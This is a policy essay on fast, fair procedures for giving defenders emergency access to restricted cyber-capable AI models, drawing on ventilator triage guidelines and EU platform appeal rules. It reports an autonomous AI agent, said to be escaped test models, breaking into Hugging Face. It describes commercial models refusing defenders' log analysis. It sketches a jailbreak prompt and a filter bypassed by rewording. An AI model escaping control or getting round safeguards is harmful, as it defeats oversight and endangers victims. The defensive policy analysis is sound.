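| Before | Approving defenders in advance | Minutes, to confirm who is calling | Impostors who first appear during a crisis | Stolen accounts; small organisations never apply |
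| During | Short written reasons | 5 to 10 minutes | Decisions with no real ground | Stock phrases |
| During | A record of the evidence | A few minutes | Later disputes about who knew what | Nobody reads it |
| During | A second reviewer | 15 minutes to an hour | One person's slip or bias | The second person simply agrees |
| During | Narrow scope | Minutes to a few hours | Harm to users who pose no danger | Part of the danger remains |
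| After | Prompt appeal | None | Wrong refusals and withdrawals | Too slow, or flooded with hopeless cases |
| After | Automatic expiry | None | Measures that continue out of habit | Routine renewal |
| After | Audit | None | Wrong approvals, and patterns across many cases | Comes after the damage |
| After | Published statistics | None | Slow or lopsided programmes | Averages hide the worst cases |
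| Lost | Consultation on the case | Weeks | Effects on outsiders | The emergency ends first |
| Lost | Full hearing beforehand | Days to weeks | Misjudging who a party is or what it intends | Attackers keep working while both sides prepare |

Both lost safeguards have partial substitutes. Hospitals and maintainers can comment on the criteria months before anyone applies. A phone call before the decision and a hearing soon after it can provide some of the protection of a full hearing, as in the court cases on emergency suspensions.

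### What can developers prepare?

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent that left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's responders first gave the log to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The responders then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it usually takes days. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the attack came from models it was testing, which had escaped.

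Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves, vetted and ready, before an incident. Nobody then has to approve the model during the attack, and any passwords in the logs stay inside the organisation. But a small hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff for this, and a free model may be too weak for harder work.

Defenders who can't run their own model need approval in advance to use someone else's. Most proposals for this use differential access, which means shaping who can use AI models with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. The 2025 paper that coined the term describes three approaches for developers: promoting wide access to low-risk abilities, managing access to riskier ones with identity checks and monitoring, and denying access to the riskiest by default, except for a few selected defenders.

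The framework also includes ideas that would make fast decisions safer. An outside body could vet applicants, especially those that compete with the developer. Access could end once the defender has finished a task, such as fixing one piece of software. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer or a government could run the model itself and give the defender only the results. An outside body would slow down an urgent case unless it had already vetted the applicant, but the other two ideas add almost no time.

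In Lawfare, the same researchers find that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the US government to negotiate agreements with developers on behalf of federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agreements would also cover future models, so a power company would not have to start again with each release. They also point out that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital could be approved for access and still be unable to afford to use it.

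Approving many defenders in advance creates more accounts for attackers to steal. Ondrejka accepts this and asks for access that developers verify, log and can audit, with emergency enrolment during major incidents. Ondrejka, who works for a company that sells planning software to military commands, declares a commercial interest. Even so, the essay usefully suggests measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool and how often models refuse approved defensive work.

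*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that every use of the most capable systems be traceable to an accountable party, through identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. These measures hold users to account, but not the developer who chose those users. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* identifies the resulting weakness of a closed programme: defence comes to depend on one vendor's private decisions about who gets access.

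The think tank R Street argues that finding and patching flaws is more effective than tiered access. The two conflict less than this suggests, because many defenders want access so they can find and patch flaws.

### What do New York's ventilator guidelines keep?

Doctors in a severe pandemic may have to make allocation decisions that are faster and graver than any access decision so far. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) cover an influenza pandemic with too few ventilators. The patient's own doctor collects the clinical facts, and a separate triage officer or committee decides who gets a ventilator. The officer first checks for conditions that would soon cause death even with aggressive treatment, then considers the patient's risk of dying, and reassesses patients on ventilators at intervals. The aim is for as many patients as possible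 to survive the present illness, regardless of how many years they might live afterwards.

If a patient's records aren't available, the officer may assume that none of the excluding conditions applies. A developer couldn't safely assume that an unknown caller is a hospital, but it could make similar assumptions when less important information is missing, so that a missing certificate doesn't delay a hospital whose identity is clear.

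The Task Force considered three ways to review these decisions. An appeal before the decision takes effect protects patients best, because it can stop a mistake in time. But it needs staff, who are scarce in a pandemic, and doctors might appeal for nearly every patient because they have a duty to argue for the patients in their care. The Task Force also thought such appeals would rarely change a decision that had followed the clinical rules. Regular review afterwards, such as daily, takes less time from urgent care and improves later decisions, but a patient may die before anyone finds the error.

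The guidelines therefore combine appeals during the emergency with later review. During the emergency, a patient or doctor can appeal only over a procedural or technical fault, for example if an officer withdrew a ventilator without considering all the relevant criteria. A committee periodically reviews every case, including those nobody complained about. Hospitals can allow more appeals if patients turn out not to need ventilators immediately, or rely on later review alone if the pandemic is too severe for appeals.

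Access programmes have less reason to limit appeals this strictly. Giving a ventilator to one patient takes it from another, but a developer can usually admit a second hospital without removing the first. Access decisions also depend more on judgements about trust, so appeals may change more of them. However, an applicant may lie to gain access and then use it to attack others, a risk that doesn't arise when allocating ventilators.

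In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for fair rationing, originally for private health insurers that refuse to pay for treatments. They argued that people who disagree about what is fair can still accept a limit if the process meets these conditions. A developer, like these insurers, is a private company that withholds something people may urgently need.

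| Condition | New York's guidelines | Access programmes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity: the rules and the reasons for them are public | The state published the full protocol and its reasoning | Published criteria, but no promise of reasons for a refusal |
| Relevance: fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant | Clinical factors only | Identity, security, experience and intended use |
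| Revision and appeal: people can challenge decisions and the rules can change | Narrow appeals, review of all cases and planned revisions | New applications or attempts, but no listed appeal |
| Enforcement: someone ensures that the other three hold | Weak, because the guidelines are voluntary | No outside body with this task |

New York's guidelines do well on the first three conditions even though decisions under them may take only minutes. A short deadline therefore doesn't explain why an access programme gives no reasons or has no appeal. The guidelines are weaker on enforcement, since a hospital can ignore them.

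Good preparation also didn't prevent a dispute about the rules themselves. The state had published a draft in 2007, invited comments and held 13 focus groups in 2011. In October 2020 opponents sued, and their *Complaint* (2020) alleges that the guidelines endanger people who permanently depend on ventilators and violate disability law. Under the guidelines, such people become subject to the allocation rules when they arrive at a hospital, so they might lose their ventilators if they seek care.

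Someone has to compare the outcomes for different kinds of applicant and have the power to change the criteria, because neither an appeal over procedure nor a review of whether officers followed the rules would correct an unfair rule. If a developer's criteria favoured companies with published security research, for example, every reviewer could apply them faithfully and still turn away rural hospitals.

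### What does EU law require after a fast decision?

Social media companies remove posts and suspend accounts quickly, often with automated tools. The EU's Digital Services Act generally lets them act before hearing the user, but then gives the user several ways to respond. The text from the Council of the European Union contains these main steps:

1. By the time a restriction starts, the platform must send the user its reasons. These include the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.
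2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software alone can't decide it.
3. The user can also go to a certified outside body, which has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform.
4. The platform sends its reasons, without personal data, to a public database. It also publishes the number of complaints and reversals and the median time to a decision.

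A second review changes many decisions. According to European Commission figures that *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates to February 2026, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, uses the largest platforms' reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with a few companies accounting for most of the 45 million complaints.

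Outside bodies disagree with platforms even more often. The Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases from April 2025 to March 2026 in which it could see the content.

A company that decided quickly and offered no review would have left nearly 50 million of these decisions uncorrected. As with the appeals over disability benefits, these figures are not error rates for all decisions, and they don't predict how many refusals an access programme would reverse.

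An outside reviewer of access decisions would also need the application file and the relevant logs. According to Dawn, Appeals Centre Europe could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because it received no content from the platform. The volume of work is manageable, since the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions at five outside bodies. Enforcement is less certain. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (January 2026) is a question about how the Commission enforces the ban on purely automated answers to complaints, and whether it plans minimum standards for outside appeals.

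The Act's deadlines would be much too long for decisions about access to an AI model. It allows 90 days for an outside decision, which is longer than the 87-day head start that organisations joining Glasswing in June 2026 could have had. An access programme could copy the Act's steps but would have to set deadlines in hours and days.

The Act's rules on trusted flaggers are a closer match. Trusted flaggers are organisations that report illegal content, and platforms must handle their reports first. A national authority approves them in advance if they have expertise, work carefully and are independent of the platforms. If a platform shows that a flagger has sent many poor reports, and the authority finds legitimate reasons to investigate, the authority suspends the flagger's status at once. It must let the flagger respond before removing the status permanently. An access programme could likewise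 suspend a member within minutes and let it respond before removing it permanently. The Act has the advantage that someone other than the platform decides.

### A hospital applies on a Friday night

Imagine a hospital that finds an intruder in its network at 9 p.m. on a Friday and has no approval for a restricted model. Under Anthropic's two-day target, an application that night would get an answer on Sunday night at the earliest. A developer with published emergency criteria and two reviewers on duty could do the following instead:

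- **9:40 p.m.** An administrator submits a short form with the hospital's legal name, what the staff have seen, and who needs the model for what.
- **9:50 p.m.** The first reviewer finds the hospital in a public register, calls the number listed there and asks for the head of IT. The reviewer ignores the number on the form, because an impostor could have supplied it.
- **10:15 p.m.** A second reviewer, who hasn't spoken to the hospital, checks the file and asks the national incident-response team to confirm the attack.
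- **10:30 p.m.** The reviewers grant two named employees 72 hours of access to analyse logs and malware, but not to write exploits. They save the evidence and send five sentences of reasons.
- **10:45 p.m.** The employees can use the model.
- **Saturday, 10 a.m.** A third reviewer reads the night's requests. The hospital also wants an exploit to test a supplier's remote-access software. The reviewer refuses in writing and refers the test to a security firm that already has approval.
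- **Monday, 10:30 p.m.** The access ends unless the hospital has qualified through the ordinary application.

The 50-minute decision keeps published criteria, written reasons, a record, a second reviewer, a narrow scope, an expiry date and a later check. It leaves out a full investigation of the hospital's security, which would matter more if the reviewers were granting a higher level.

The procedure gets harder if nobody answers the phone, perhaps because the attack has disabled it. The reviewers then refuse direct access and say they couldn't confirm the request. The hospital's director can appeal by video call to another reviewer, who answers by 1 a.m. Meanwhile, an approved incident-response firm could run the model on the hospital's logs, so the developer wouldn't have to trust an unknown caller. The firm would need advance permission to serve customers.

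Two reviewers also couldn't handle a widespread attack. If 40 hospitals applied that night and each case took the pair 40 minutes, they would need almost 27 hours. If a health ministry had confirmed a list of hospitals in advance, the reviewers would only have to call each hospital back and check the named users.

An intruder who controls the hospital's phones and email might still fool everyone. With this access, the intruder could study how defenders recognise malware, which is harmful but less harmful than having an unlimited supply of exploits.

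### A report that a model's safeguards have failed

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, a researcher sends a developer a prompt that gets past the filters of a commercially available model.

- **9:15 a.m.** An engineer on duty saves the report and opens a record of the decision.
- **9:30 a.m.** Two testers try the prompt on the model, on several weaker models and on one that anyone can download.
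- **11 a.m.** All the models can find the simple flaw in the report, but only the developer's model can turn a harder flaw into a working exploit. The logs show three other accounts using the prompt since Monday.
- **11:30 a.m.** The developer suspends the three accounts for 72 hours and sends their owners reasons and a way to complain. A temporary filter passes suspicious coding requests to a weaker model. Vetted defenders keep their access, because they already have permission for such work.
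- **2 p.m.** The testers get past the temporary filter by changing a few words. The developer blocks all exploit-related work for general users for 24 hours.
- **6 p.m.** One account owner shows that it was testing its own software. A reviewer who took no part in the suspension restores the account, but the new block still applies to it.
- **Wednesday, 2 p.m.** The block ends unless two people renew it with written reasons. By then a better filter has passed its tests, so they let it end.

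Comparing the models takes 90 minutes here and guards against withdrawing a model that gives attackers nothing new. But the three accounts can keep producing exploits during that time. If the report had included evidence of attacks in progress, the developer should have blocked the risky work first and run the comparison during the block. The 24-hour limit would be the same.

The developer loses revenue when it restricts a model, so it may be too quick to call a bypass harmless. A government testing institute could repeat the comparison the same day. If officials order the restriction themselves, they can include the prompt and the unclassified evidence in the order. US officials did not do this in June 2026.

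### Do appeals help impostors?

Every appeal gives impostors another chance to deceive a reviewer. Whether to allow appeals despite this risk depends on how much harm a wrong approval does and how well the second reviewer can tell impostors from defenders.

Suppose a developer has refused 100 applicants, 30 of them legitimate. On appeal, it admits 24 of the 30 legitimate applicants and 2% of the 70 impostors, or 1.4 on average. As in the earlier model of delay, a legitimate defender loses one unit for each day without access. If the 24 would otherwise have waited 87 days each, the appeals save them 24 × 87 = 2,088 units.

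If each wrong approval does 200 units of harm, the impostors cause 280 units, and the appeals are clearly worthwhile. If each does 2,000 units of harm, they cause 2,800, and the appeals do more harm than good. To break even in that case, the reviewers must admit no more than about 1.5% of the impostors. Appeals over basic defensive access can therefore be generous, while appeals over exploit-writing need very accurate reviewers. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier model.)

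A developer can also limit abuse without abolishing appeals. It can keep a refused applicant at the lower level until the appeal ends. It can also require the appeal to present new evidence or identify a specific mistake, much as New York limits urgent appeals to procedural faults. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who often send manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time if they continue. It also lets platforms remove deceptive bulk commercial content without giving reasons.

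### Do reasons reveal too much?

Disclosing some details of how a decision is made would help an impostor prepare more convincing documents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem in research funding. In its design, an AI model scores applications inside a sealed part of a computer, so applicants can't see the model or the scoring rules and tailor their applications to them. A human panel sees the scores with justifications, makes the decision and logs its disagreements with the AI. Applicants could still infer some of the rules from who wins funding, but they would need many results.

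Keeping all reasons for refusal secret doesn't fully protect an access programme, because an applicant who may reapply every seven days can change one document at a time and see what works.

A developer can tell the applicant about facts the applicant already knows or could correct, such as an expired accreditation or an unanswered phone call. It can keep its methods for detecting forgeries and the names of its informants in a confidential file, which an independent reviewer reads on appeal. Independent review matters most when a refusal rests entirely on the confidential file, because the applicant then has little to answer.

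### Can later review make up for a wrong approval?

Not fully, because it can only shorten the misuse, warn likely victims and deter people who expect someone to check.

A hospital study suggests that prompt checks deter some people. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning that night, and 4 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who got no warning. More than a quarter of the repeat violations in the unwarned group came within ten days, so a monthly audit would have been too late to prevent many of them.

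The study covers one centre, and one of its authors works for a company that sells monitoring software. The employees were also identifiable people with jobs to lose. A warning might work equally well on an approved security tester who uses a model for private purposes, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Hospitals have also long allowed emergency access to records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual arrangement, "break-the-glass" access, in which a clinician may override the normal controls in an emergency but must give a justification, and the system logs the access for later review. This can save an unconscious patient, but staff may come to use it for ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient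 records by authorising themselves. With so many exceptions, reviewers would struggle to find the improper ones.

Emergency access to an AI model should be rare enough that someone can check every case by the next morning, and the developer's reviewers, not the applicant, should decide whether to grant it. Even then, someone who misuses a model that writes exploits could do damage in one night that no later review can repair. An unknown applicant should therefore get help with its logs that night, directly or through an approved firm, but should not be able to use the model to write exploits until the full check is complete.
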